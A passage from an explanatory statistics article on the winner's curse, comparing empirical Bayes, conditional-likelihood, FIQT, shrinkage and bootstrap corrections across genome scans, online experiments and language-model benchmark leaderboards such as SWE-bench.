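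But nobody observes the prior directly, and errors blur it so much that very different priors can produce almost the same scores. The analyst therefore has to choose how smooth the prior should be. Efron fitted priors with 5, 20 and 80 parameters to the 3,200 scores in the single cluster. The most flexible fit put nearly all its weight on three points, although the true distribution was smooth. The average error was still within 0.01 of the ideal for all three fits. The choice matters more for a single candidate, because if the fitted prior consists of three points, no score can lead to an estimate above the highest of them. Efron prefers to start with a smooth prior and check that it reproduces the observed scores, and he admits that the choice is subjective.

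### Few scores at the top

Average error understates how uncertain the correction is for the winner, because most candidates are near the middle of the distribution, where scores are plentiful, while the winner is at the edge. Suppose two neighboring bins, each half a standard error wide, hold 8 and 4 candidates. The log slope between them is −1.39 per standard error, so the discount is 1.39 standard errors. Its sampling uncertainty is about 1.22, nearly as large as the discount. With 800 and 400 candidates in the bins, the uncertainty would be only 0.12.

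An early data set shows how bad this can get. Alexander Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years and recorded how often he caught each species. For counts of this kind, Robbins found a counterpart to Tweedie's formula:

expected count for a species caught x times = (x + 1) × (number of species caught x + 1 times) / (number of species caught x times).

The expected count is the average catch over many repetitions of the same two years. Corbet caught 10 species 20 times each, 11 species 21 times and 5 species 22 times. The formula gives an expected count of 23.1 for the species caught 20 times and only 10 for those caught 21 times, though species caught more often should have a higher expected count. Efron smoothed the numbers before applying the formula, but the estimates still rose and fell widely for the species caught most often. Fitting a curve to the prior instead gave estimates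 that lay on a nearly straight line.

The same formula works for rare failures in a test, where the best candidates are at the low end. If 20 models have no failures and 10 have one, we should expect a model with none to have 1 × 10/20, or 0.5, failures in another test of the same length. There can be more data at this end, because many good candidates may have zero or one failure.

When few scores lie near the winner, the slope there depends mainly on the type of curve the analyst chose and on lower scores. For gene 610 the choice of curve has a moderate effect, because the thousands of other genes keep the fitted curves similar. Three reasonable fits give estimates of 4.11, 4.03 and 3.94, so the discount ranges from 1.18 to 1.35.

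Modeling the prior does not remove this problem, but a smooth prior can work with far fewer scores. In another of Efron's simulations, the analyst has 50 scores, 47 of them below 5, and wants to estimate the true value of one more candidate that scored 5. Under the fitted prior, the most likely true value is 3.8, and the chance that the true value exceeds 5 is 18%. This estimated distribution is reasonably close to the correct one.

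An estimated prior is uncertain, and a posterior computed without allowing for this is too narrow. To account for the uncertainty, Efron draws many artificial data sets from the fitted model, fits a prior to each and averages these priors. The averaged prior was 55% wider than the original fit with 15 scores, 27% wider with 50 and 4% wider with 400. These figures don't include the error from choosing the wrong type of curve, since every refit uses the same type.

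### Why a posterior mean needs no correction for selection

Tweedie's formula has no term for gene 610's rank as first out of 6,033 genes. Efron explains this by imagining an endless supply of past genes that all had a z-value of exactly 5.29. If the prior is right, their average true effect is the posterior mean. Gene 610 is one more draw from that supply, whether the researchers chose it in advance or noticed it because it topped the list.

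The posterior is already conditional on all the scores, and the scores determine which gene ranked first, so learning the ranking adds no information. The posterior mean is therefore correct on average for the top candidate, the top ten or any other set chosen by looking only at the scores. The argument fails if the choice also uses other information about the true values. For example, a developer who publishes results only for models that did badly in private tests changes the mix of true values behind any given score.

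The statistician Philip Dawid stated the general principle in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes, which García Rasines quotes as saying that "no further adjustment for selection is required". Dawid also saw that this looks paradoxical. An analyst who knows little about the true values often uses a flat prior, which spreads them evenly over a huge range. The posterior mean is then the raw score. But a winner's raw score is too high on average, so it is hard to see why it should become correct when a Bayesian calculation produces it.

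The flat prior is at fault. If true values were spread that widely, luck would rarely decide which candidate wins, and the winner's score would need almost no correction. A flat prior produces a flat density of scores, and because the density's slope is zero, the correction in Tweedie's formula is zero too. García Rasines points out that after selection, a flat prior, which statisticians call "uninformative", makes the strong assumption that selection hardly matters.

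### When selection does change the posterior

Daniel Yekutieli argued in 2012 that Bayesian estimates sometimes need an adjustment, depending on how the selection happened. García Rasines illustrates this with a school whose pupils take an exam and a university that admits those with grades above some limit. Someone at the university sees only the admitted students' grades. The ordinary posterior is right for estimating each student's own ability. Able students are more likely to pass the limit, so they are overrepresented among those admitted, and this exactly offsets the selection of lucky grades.

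It is different if the person wants to know the average ability of all the pupils at the school. That is a single fixed number, and selecting high grades does nothing to raise it. The grades have passed through a filter and the quantity of interest has not, so nothing offsets the lucky grades. The correct posterior divides the usual one by the probability of selection:

adjusted posterior ∝ prior × likelihood / (probability of selection given the true value).

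A developer who reruns a noisy test on one model until it passes, and reports only the last result, creates the same problem. The model's true value stays the same across reruns, and only the error changes. The adjustment can be large. Suppose the true value comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, the error has the same standard deviation, and the developer reports the first score above zero. If that score is 0.1, the ordinary posterior mean is 0.05, but the adjusted mean is about −0.58. Picking the best of many different models in one round of testing is like the case of the individual students, so the ordinary posterior is correct there.

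Even then, it is right only on average over the prior. In another of García Rasines's examples, true values have a standard deviation of one, errors have a variance of 0.2, and only candidates with scores above zero are analyzed. Bayesian 90% intervals contain the true value for 90% of the selected candidates. But the lower end of an interval is never below −0.67, so the interval always misses for a candidate with a true value of −1. About 1% of such candidates are selected. Intervals for stronger candidates contain the true value often enough to bring the average up to 90%. Someone who wants protection for each true value separately can use the adjusted posterior, which gives more weight to candidates that were unlikely to be selected.

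### What a wrong prior does to the winner

Selection also biases the shrunken estimate if the prior is wrong. If an analyst in the earlier accuracy example takes the standard deviation between models to be 6 points instead of the true 3, a score of 80% shrinks to 76.9% instead of 73.6%. This mistake averages out for a model chosen at random, because scores above and below the mean err in opposite directions, but it doesn't for the highest-scoring model. The estimate would be about 2.6 points too high on average for the highest-scoring of ten such models and about 4.2 for the highest-scoring of a hundred, whereas the number of candidates has no effect when the prior is right.

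Empirical Bayes estimates fall between these cases, because their prior is only approximately right and comes from the same scores that determined the winner. Efron asked in 2010 how far they share true Bayes estimates' immunity to selection bias, and left the question open. His simulation with exponential true values is encouraging, but each run had 1,000 candidates and a prior that a smooth curve fits well.

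### Which candidates belong in the comparison

A prior describes a group, and the analyst has to decide which cases belong to it, which Efron calls the question of relevance. The choice matters little to someone who cares only about total error. In his example, an insurer planning next year's rates could pool traffic accidents with flood damage and still reduce the total error of its forecasts. But nobody would want flood claims to influence the estimate for a particular driver.

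Efron's 2019 paper shows how much an estimate can depend on the choice of comparison group. Researchers scanned the brains of six dyslexic children and six others and computed a z-value for the difference at each of 15,443 locations. One location, 60 units from the back of the brain, had a z-value of 3.0. Scores rose and fell along the length of the brain, so Efron subtracted the typical value at that distance, 0.7, which left 2.3. He then estimated the true value behind the 2.3 using five different comparison groups.

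| Distance from back of brain | Locations | Estimated true value | Standard error of estimate | Chance that true value exceeds 2.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 15,443 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 40 to 80 | 10,462 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 50 to 70 | 5,249 | 1.15 | 0.05 | 11% |
| 55 to 65 | 2,401 | 1.40 | 0.06 | 19% |
| 60 only | 186 | 1.32 | 0.15 | 20% |

The estimate more than doubles as the group narrows. The standard errors don't reflect this, because they measure only the uncertainty within each group. They are also somewhat too small, because neighboring locations have correlated scores. A narrower group is more similar to the location in question but has fewer scores for estimating the prior, so the standard error triples from the broadest group to the narrowest.

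No calculation can determine which row is right. Efron regards this as partly a scientific question, here one for neuroscientists, and he doubts that they could always answer it. It is safest to choose the group before looking at the scores, because an analyst who chooses it afterwards can pick whichever of the five answers looks best, which reintroduces selection bias.

A candidate's score can sometimes be evidence that it doesn't belong in the group. Efron's remedy, an alternative to the capped shrinkage used for Clemente, lets a candidate partly "opt out" of the group. The analyst assumes in advance that each candidate has, say, a 5% chance of coming from a much wider distribution, then updates this chance using the score. For the candidate that scored 5 when 47 of the 50 others scored less, the chance rises to 8.8%. The estimate is a mixture, with 91.2% of the weight on the shrunken posterior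 and 8.8% on the candidate's unshrunken score. This raises the chance that the candidate's true value exceeds 5 from 18% to 21%. The unshrunken score would get more weight if it were further from the group, but the analyst still has to choose the initial 5% and the width of the alternative distribution.

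## Correcting effects that were reported because they passed a threshold

Many studies report every effect that passes a test of statistical significance, rather than a single winner, and leave out the rest. This also inflates the reported effects, because a weak effect is more likely to pass when chance has raised its estimate. Geneticists and technology companies have compared corrections for this inflation on large collections of real results. A safety test that a model has to pass before release is the same kind of threshold.

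### Why genome scans exaggerate effects

A genome scan measures a trait such as height in many people and tests whether it is linked to any of a million or more genetic variants, which are places where people's DNA differs. Even if no variant had any effect, the usual 5% significance level would produce about 50,000 false discoveries in a million tests. Geneticists therefore use a level of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 5% divided by a million and requires a z-value beyond ±5.45.

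Most variants have weak effects, so few reach this level without luck. The table shows how much luck a variant needs, depending on its true z-value (its true effect divided by the standard error).

| True z-value | Chance of passing | Average z-value when it passes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 5.78 | 93% |
| 4 | 7% | 5.90 | 47% |
| 5.45 | 50% | 6.25 | 15% |
| 8 | 99.5% | 8.02 | 0.2% |

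The bias is worst when a study has little power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect, and when the threshold is extreme (So, Yip and Sham, 2010, *Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases*). Genome scans often have both problems. According to *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis*, the overestimation disappears only at 100% power. Larger samples help because true z-values grow with the square root of the sample size. With four times as many people, a variant's true z-value rises from 4 to 8, and the overestimation falls from 47% to almost nothing.

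### Dividing by the chance of passing

The most direct correction changes the likelihood. If a variant's true z-value is μ, its observed z-value has the normal density φ(z − μ). A report that includes only z-values beyond a threshold c cuts out the middle of this density. What remains has to be divided by the probability of passing so that it adds up to one again:

L(μ) = φ(z − μ) / [Φ(μ − c) + Φ(−μ − c)].

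Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the two terms in the denominator are the chances of passing at the upper and lower ends. With z fixed at the observed value, L is the conditional likelihood of each possible μ. Small true values rarely pass, so their denominator is tiny, which makes them much more plausible than they would be without it. When they do pass, they usually land just above the threshold.

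The simplest estimate is the μ with the highest conditional likelihood. Setting the derivative of log L to zero gives

z − μ = average error of z-values that pass when the true value is μ.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, describe this as an iterative bias correction. The right-hand side is the bias to subtract, but it depends on the unknown μ, so the analyst looks for the μ that makes both sides equal.

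For a z-value of 5.6, just above the genome-wide threshold, the corrected value is 0.5. The correction removes over 90% of the effect because a variant with a true z-value of 0.5 would average 5.6 in the rare scans where it passed the threshold. A z-value of 8, far above the threshold, barely changes, to 7.98.

The estimate is very uncertain near the threshold. For an observed z-value of 5.6, the conditional likelihood at a true z-value of 3 is 79% of its maximum, so a tiny effect and a moderate one fit the data almost equally well. Ghosh and colleagues, who proposed the method for genome scans in 2008, therefore added two estimates. One is the mean of the likelihood curve after it is scaled to have an area of one, and the other is the average of that mean and the maximum-likelihood estimate. A further estimate, described by So and colleagues, is the true z-value for which the observed one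 would be the median of those that pass the threshold. For an observed z-value of 5.6, the mean is 2.6, the average is 1.5 and the median-based estimate is 1.1. For a z-value of 8, these three and the maximum-likelihood estimate all lie between 7.9 and 8.0.

The mean of the curve is a posterior mean with a flat prior, adjusted for selection as it was for the developer who reruns a test until it passes. The method is based on what one fixed variant would show in repeated scans and uses no information from other variants, so it can't account for the fact that most variants have almost no effect, or that a particular trait has hundreds of strong ones.

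### Shrinking through p-values

Bigdeli, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *A simple yet accurate correction for winner's curse*, use the other variants without estimating a prior or a density. Their method, FIQT (short for FDR inverse quantile transformation), has three steps:

1. Turn each z-value into a two-sided p-value, the probability of a z-value at least that far from zero if the variant has no effect.
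2. Adjust the p-values for multiple testing. Sort them, and multiply the k-th smallest by N/k, where N is the number of variants. If a larger p-value ends up with a smaller product, use that smaller product for both, so that the order stays the same.
3. Turn each adjusted p-value p* back into a z-value with the original sign: estimate = sign(z) × Φ⁻¹(1 − p*/2).

The adjustment in the second step controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the variants an analyst calls significant. Suppose a variant in a scan of a million has a z-value of 5.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸. If this is the smallest p-value, the adjustment multiplies it by a million, and the resulting 0.021 corresponds to a z-value of 2.3. If 99 other variants have smaller p-values, the multiplier is only 10,000 and the estimate is 3.7. The same z-value is therefore reduced less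 in a scan with many strong results, as it would be with empirical Bayes. The reduction is also smaller for extreme z-values, so a z-value of 10 that ranks first becomes 8.5.

The justification for FIQT is an analogy. Correcting for the winner's curse moves z-values toward zero, and adjusting for multiple tests moves p-values toward one, which corresponds to a z-value of zero. But an adjusted p-value concerns the risk of a false discovery, not the expected size of an effect, so step 3 isn't guaranteed to return a posterior mean. The case for FIQT is therefore empirical. In simulations modeled on 180 known height variants, Bigdeli and colleagues found that it usually had a lower mean squared error than empirical Bayes when the sample was large and there were many real signals. Its estimates varied less, though they were often more biased. FIQT doesn't provide standard errors.

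They also tested FIQT by using an early genome scan for schizophrenia to predict the results of a later one with about four times as many participants. The early scan had found 11 significant regions. True z-values should double with four times the sample, so they doubled the FIQT estimates from the early scan and counted the regions that would then pass the threshold. This predicted 46 regions, of which 34 overlapped the 105 that the larger scan found. Doubling the raw z-values instead would have produced many false predictions, because every variant beyond ±2.73 would pass, and about 0.6% of variants with no effect exceed that value by chance. However, 18 of the 34 correct regions lie in one stretch of chromosome 6 that already contained 5 of the original 11, so the success rate is less impressive than it looks. Outside that stretch, the method raised the number of correct regions from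 6 to 16.

### Three corrections for the same genes

The prostate cancer study from the previous section tested 6,033 genes. Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests gives a threshold of 4.46, which three genes pass. The table compares the maximum of the conditional likelihood, the FIQT estimate and Efron's empirical Bayes estimate from Tweedie's formula.

| Gene | z-value | Conditional likelihood | FIQT | Empirical Bayes |
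|---|---|---|---|---|
| 610 | 5.29 | 4.55 | 3.38 | 4.11 |
| 1720 | 4.83 | 2.45 | 2.87 | 3.65 |
| 332 | 4.47 | 0.40 | 2.48 | 3.24 |

Conditional likelihood corrects the top gene the least and the third gene by far the most. Its estimates fall by more than 4 points as the z-values fall by 0.82. The estimates from the other two methods, which use all 6,033 genes, change much more gradually.

Only the conditional likelihood estimate depends on the threshold. If the analyst had reported every gene beyond ±4, that estimate for gene 332 would be 2.7 instead of 0.4, even though the data for every gene would be the same. This dependence makes sense for someone who sees only the published results and knows the rule used to select them. An analyst who has all the scores can do better by using them. FIQT gives the lowest estimate for the top gene, which fits Bigdeli and colleagues' description of the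 method as conservative.

### Simulated scans and three real traits

In *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, Forde, Hemani and Ferguson compared these methods on a large scale and added several variants of empirical Bayes and a new bootstrap method. To imitate the selection, the bootstrap method adds fresh random error to every observed effect, ranks the results, and records how far the effect at each rank exceeds its original value. A smooth curve through these excesses gives the correction for each z-value. The method tends to correct too little because it treats the observed effects as the true ones, which are less spread out. In a scan with normal errors and no real effects, it would remove only about 71% of each z-value.

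The main simulations had a million variants, with neighboring variants correlated as in real DNA. They varied the sample size (30,000 or 300,000 people), the share of the trait's variation that is genetic (30% or 80%) and the share of variants with an effect (0.1% or 1%), with 100 data sets for each of the eight combinations. At the strict threshold, the bootstrap lowered the root mean squared error among significant variants by 15% on average, and FIQT and the better versions of empirical Bayes did similarly well. Conditional likelihood often gave a larger error than no correction, especially with 300,000 people. It overcorrected variants near the threshold, and its estimates varied more.

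Real data pose a problem because nobody knows the true effects. Forde and colleagues took body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes from UK Biobank, a health database with about 333,000 suitable participants for each trait, and split the participants randomly into halves. One half served as the discovery scan. The other half gave estimates that had not gone through any selection, and then the two halves swapped roles. The second half's estimates are also noisy, so the error measure subtracts their average squared standard error:

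estimated error = average of (corrected effect − effect in the other half)² − average squared standard error in the other half.

The result can be negative by chance. The table shows it in thousandths for variants that passed the strict threshold. The second version of empirical Bayes forces the estimated density to fall toward both tails.

| Method | BMI 1 | BMI 2 | Diabetes 1 | Diabetes 2 | Height 1 | Height 2 |
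|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.65 | 1.48 | 6.41 | 3.58 | 1.42 | 2.06 |
| Conditional likelihood, maximum | 1.67 | 1.62 | 8.11 | 2.17 | 4.57 | 4.08 |
| Conditional likelihood, average of two | 1.08 | 1.03 | 9.03 | 1.59 | 3.55 | 3.03 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.36 | 0.58 | 23.54 | 3.71 | 1.09 | 1.46 |
| Empirical Bayes, falling tails | 0.33 | 0.58 | 7.19 | 2.52 | 1.16 | 1.41 |
| Bootstrap | 0.33 | 0.57 | 19.64 | −0.40 | 1.11 | 1.48 |
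| FIQT | 0.39 | 0.56 | 23.90 | −1.30 | 1.15 | 1.49 |

For body mass index and height, the methods that use all the variants clearly beat no correction and differ little from each other. The bootstrap did best on average, lowering mean squared error by 40%, or roughly 23% on the root scale that the simulations used. Conditional likelihood more than doubled the error for height in the first half. Height has about 70,000 significant variants, many of them strong, and a method that corrects each variant separately can't take this into account.

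In the first diabetes scan, every correction increased the error, and three of them more than tripled it. That scan had only 31 significant variants. Most were neighbors that carried the same signal, and only two were left after Forde and colleagues removed correlated variants. The discovery half happened to underestimate these effects (94% of the 31 variants had larger estimates in the other half), so shrinkage moved the estimates further from the truth. A correction that is right on average can easily be wrong for two signals. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant signals before relying on empirical Bayes, the bootstrap or FIQT.

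Correlation also distorts the density curve that empirical Bayes fits to the scores. A cluster of neighboring variants in the tail looks like a real bump in the density. On the inner side of a bump, Tweedie's formula can leave scores almost unchanged or even raise them. The version with falling tails prevents this, and its error in the first diabetes scan was less than a third of the ordinary version's.

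With a looser threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁴, which lets in many more variants that pass by chance, every method beat no correction in all six comparisons. Empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and FIQT lowered the mean squared error by 65–70% on average. The estimates also needed the most correction at this threshold, where over 98% of the selected diabetes variants had smaller estimates in the other half.

### Experiments that decide what to launch

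Technology companies test changes to their products by showing the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. They usually launch a change only if the measured improvement is significant, so the measured gains of launched changes are too high on average. Companies are better placed than most scientists to correct this, because they can estimate a prior from hundreds of past experiments.

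Dimmery, Bakshy and Sekhon (2019), in *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments*, applied James–Stein shrinkage to 17 Facebook experiments that each compared between 3 and 72 versions of a message. They treated the measured results as true and simulated smaller experiments from them. Shrinkage lowered the mean squared error by about 15% on average and didn't raise it in any experiment, but estimates for the most extreme versions often became less accurate, as Clemente's did. The simulation probably exaggerates this loss, since measured results are more spread out than true effects.

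A normal prior fits such effects badly. Deng and colleagues split each of 1,026 Microsoft experiments into two random halves and looked at the 168 with a p-value below 0.1 in one half. Effects were smaller in the other half, but the largest ones were nearly the same size in both. They therefore used a prior with three parts: a spike at exactly zero, a normal distribution for small improvements, and a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution for rare breakthroughs. In their experience, a measure such as revenue shows no sign of movement in 70–80% of experiments on a mature product.

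They fitted the prior on half of their experiments and tested it on the other half. Among 68 significant results for user engagement, the root mean squared error was 6.38 without correction, 5.47 with a normal prior, 3.88 with conditional likelihood and 3.33 with the three-part prior. Conditional likelihood did much better here than in the genome scans, probably because so many of these changes had no effect that a severe correction near the threshold was appropriate. But the confidence intervals from conditional likelihood were more than twice as wide as the uncorrected ones.

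For a new product without past experiments, Deng and colleagues suggest guessing the odds that a change has any effect, then using the p-value to limit how much the result can raise those odds. With prior odds of 1 to 7, a p-value of 0.01 raises the odds to at most 8 to 7, so the analyst keeps about 53% of the measured effect.

### Local shrinkage factors

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, wanted a correction for Meta's experiments that preserves large effects and needs only simple arithmetic. Ordinary shrinkage assumes that true effects have mean zero and a single variance τ², estimated from past experiments. Their method multiplies τ² by a factor λ that differs between experiments. A larger λ widens the prior, so the method shrinks that experiment's measured effect less.

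Each λ has its own prior, which gives the true effects a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. A full analysis would average over all values of λ. To save computation, the method fixes λ at its most probable value, with the measured effect x standing in for the unknown true effect:

λ = (x² + τ²) / 4τ².

The prior variance for this experiment is then λτ² = (x² + τ²)/4, and with standard error σ the estimate is

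estimate = x × λτ² / (λτ² + σ²).

The table compares this with ordinary shrinkage when σ and τ both equal one.

| Measured effect | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 3.24 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 7.54 |

Hybrid shrinkage corrects small effects proportionally more than large ones. It removes 4σ²x/(x² + τ² + 4σ²), which fades to zero for very large effects and never exceeds one standard error, whatever the past experiments looked like. The limited estimator for the baseball players has a similar cap and the same weakness. Luck inflates the best of a hundred equally good candidates by roughly 2.5 standard errors, and hybrid shrinkage would leave at least 1.5 of those uncorrected. This happens because each result helps to set its own prior, so a lucky result is treated as evidence that large effects are common.

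In simulations where the true effects followed the assumed normal distribution, ordinary shrinkage was unbiased after selection and more accurate than hybrid shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage was clearly better when the true effects had heavy tails or a mean well above the assumed zero. Mudd and colleagues also simulated launches that depended on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, while the analysis corrected only one. If the two were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage corrected too much. Hybrid shrinkage was less biased but still had a larger mean squared error.

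The test on real data used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average absolute difference from the repeated result was 1.280 thousandths for the raw effects, 1.121 with ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 with hybrid shrinkage. Hybrid shrinkage lowered the error by 21%, compared with 12% for ordinary shrinkage, which had pulled the largest effects too far toward zero. Noise in the repeated experiments adds to all three figures, so the improvement relative to the true effects may be larger.

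It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from correcting the winner's curse. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in a shorter version with the same title, also report how often the 90% intervals were right. The raw intervals were right 92% of the time, and the intervals from both kinds of shrinkage 91% of the time. If selection had strongly inflated these 167 effects, the raw intervals should have been wrong much more often. The test is good evidence that hybrid shrinkage improves ordinary forecasts at Meta, but weaker evidence that it corrects results a company picked because they were the best.

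## How much the scores of leading language models are inflated

Language model leaderboards are hard to correct with a method that relies on a prior. Dozens of models attempt the same few hundred tasks, and the best often score within a point or two of each other, so luck can easily decide the order at the top. Three other corrections need no prior, but each has a drawback.

### Scoring the winner on held-out tasks

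The simplest correction is to split the tasks into two parts, pick the winner using the first and report its score on the second. Luck in the first part can't affect the reported score, so sampling error no longer biases it. The analyst can choose the winner in any way that uses only the first part. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, note that even an informal look at that part is allowed.

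Choosing a model on half the tasks and scoring it on the other half makes the score less precise, with a standard error about 41% larger than if all the tasks were used. It also makes the choice worse. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2023), in *Inference on Winners*, simulated this with data from JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. Picking the best site with half of the data, instead of all of it, lowered the true effect at the chosen site by $514 on average, or about 26%. Writing new tasks after the choice avoids this loss but takes more work.

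Cross-fitting recovers some precision by swapping the roles of the two halves of the data and averaging the results. In simulations of two-treatment experiments, Berman and colleagues found that it removed bias best when the treatments were similar, but that no correction did best when they were far apart. On a leaderboard, a different model may score best in each half, and the averaged result then describes neither model.

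Xu and colleagues choose the top model using all tasks, and split the tasks only to estimate how much its score is inflated. They split the tasks in half at random many times, and each time measure how far the first-half winner's score falls on the second half. They multiply the average drop by 1/√2, because the full leaderboard has twice as many tasks as each half and so about 1/√2 times the inflation. They then subtract the result from the top score on the full leaderboard.

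### The m-out-of-N bootstrap

A bootstrap simulates repeated testing by drawing tasks at random from the existing test, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. Each resampled test produces a new leaderboard with its own winner. The bootstrap treats scores on the existing test as the true scores, so the winner's curse in a resampled test is the winner's score on that test minus the same model's score on the existing test.

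The ordinary bootstrap, which draws as many tasks as the test contains, underestimates the inflation because it treats the observed differences as the true ones. The bootstrap correction for genome scans does the same.

The m-out-of-N bootstrap draws only m of the N tasks. Smaller draws are noisier, so models with nearly equal scores trade places almost as freely as equally good models would. The analyst then scales the result down to the noise level of the full test:

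adjustment = √(m/N) × average over draws of (winner's score in the draw − the same model's score on all N tasks).

Xu and colleagues set m to N^0.9, which is 268 for a test of 500 tasks. Each draw keeps all models' results on a task together, so the method accounts for models that tend to fail on the same tasks. It also adjusts the scores of the models ranked second, third and so on.

It is difficult to choose m, the number of tasks in each bootstrap draw. For two equally good models with normal errors, the bootstrap detects an average share of 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true inflation, where N is the total number of tasks. With 500 tasks, that share is 71% for the ordinary bootstrap, which draws 500 each time, 81% for draws of 268 and 96% for draws of 41. Xu and colleagues simulated two models with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% and got matching results. The winner's score was about 1.2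 points too high, and the correction reduced this error to 0.22 points with draws of 268 tasks and 0.05 with draws of 41.

But small draws also hide real differences. When the better model's true rate was 60%, it almost always won because it was better, and its score was inflated by less than 0.01 points. The method still subtracted 0.18 points with the larger draws and 0.82 with the smaller ones. No general rule gives the best m. In further simulations with 2 to 100 models, an exponent of 0.9 gave an error within 8% of the best exponent's, except when all models were exactly equal. In that case, smaller draws did clearly better.

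### Conditioning on having come first

The third correction considers only the cases in which the same model wins. Andrews and colleagues treat the runner-up's score as a threshold that the winner had to pass, so the winner's score follows a normal distribution with everything below the threshold cut off. Let x be the winner's score, l the runner-up's score and σ the standard error. If the models' errors are independent, the corrected estimate is the value of μ that solves

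[1 − Φ((x − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((l − μ)/σ)] = 1/2.

A model with true value μ would then score above x in half of the cases in which it scores above l. The estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whichever model wins. The table shows how much the estimate subtracts from the score, in standard errors.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.31 |
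| 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 3.30 |

The correction barely lowers a clear winner's score, but it lowers a narrow winner's score by far more than the average winner's curse. Conditional likelihood behaves the same way near a significance threshold. If two models tie for first, as on one leaderboard below, no finite μ solves the equation.

The winning JOBSTART site had a large lead, so the correction changed its estimated effect by at most $3. In a second application, Andrews and colleagues chose neighborhoods in 50 American regions by the later earnings of children from poor families there. Without correction, the estimated advantage of these neighborhoods was 12.25 percentiles of the income distribution, with 95% intervals averaging 1.13 percentiles wide. Conditioning lowered the estimate to 8.19 percentiles and widened the intervals to an average of 21.46, too wide to be of much use.

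Their remedy is a hybrid method that first computes an interval wide enough to cover every candidate's true value at once, then solves the conditional problem only within that interval. For the neighborhoods, this gave an estimate of 10.27 and intervals 3.58 wide. Zrnic and Fithian point out that the hybrid interval never quite matches the ordinary one, even when the winner is obvious.

The hybrid method also gives up part of the guarantee. Its intervals contain the true value often enough on average over all possible winners, but not necessarily for each winner. Neufeld and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simpler method that also guarantees only the average. In their example, one candidate was truly four standard errors better than the rest. The method's 90% intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time, but only 81% of the time when a worse candidate won.

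Another approach adds random noise when choosing the winner, which leaves more information for estimating the winner's value. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a version in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* and propose it for the top models on leaderboards, among other uses. Zrnic and Fithian note that the noise in all such methods lowers the quality of the candidate chosen.

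### Fourteen leaderboards

Xu and colleagues applied the m-out-of-N bootstrap to 14 benchmarks, using leaderboard data dated between August 2024 and April 2026. In the SWE-bench benchmarks, models try to fix real software problems, and the Tau2 benchmarks simulate customer service. AlpacaEval and WildBench use a language model to grade answers, and LiveBench covers coding, language and following instructions. The leading tier in the last column contains the models that the statistical test cannot clearly separate from the leader.

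| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score (%) | Adjustment (points) | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.8 | 1.09 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 510 | 12 | 36.5 | 0.63 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
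| Tau2 Retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2 | 2.20 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 0.53 | 3 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 0.12 | 1 |
| LiveBench Coding | 128 | 81 | 86.7 | 1.11 | 2 |
| LiveBench Language | 140 | 81 | 69.8 | 1.90 | 4 |
| LiveBench Instruction Following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

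The adjustments exceed one point on seven benchmarks, and the two largest come from tests with only 50 tasks. The adjustment is small where the leader is far ahead, as on Tau2 Telecom and the pooled LiveBench test.

On SWE-bench Verified, two models tie at 79.2%, and the correction lowers both to 78.3%. This reduction of 0.90 points is the average of the adjustments for first and second place, and the adjustment for first place alone is 1.12 points. Inflation of 0.9 points barely affects how capable these models seem, but it matters for claims of a new record. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9.

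The order at the top is also uncertain. When the bootstrap redraws the tasks, the two leaders come first in 30.5% and 29.0% of draws, and the third model in 26.4%. To form tiers, Xu and colleagues take the range of ranks that each model occupies in the middle 80% of draws, and group models whose ranges all share at least one rank. This puts 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier, or 29 if the ranges cover 99% of draws. In *The Leaderboard Lottery*, which uses a different method and data modeled on another leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best model at most 58% of the time, and 8 to 35 models could plausibly have been the best.

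The size of the adjustment depends partly on m. Xu and colleagues tried exponents from 0.4 to 0.9, and 0.9 gave the smallest adjustment on every benchmark. With an exponent of 0.4, the adjustment for first place on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.91 points instead of 1.12. Assumptions about the tasks affected this adjustment less. Assuming that all tasks from the same software project become easier or harder together raised it to 1.16 points, although it also cut the leading tier from 13 models to four.

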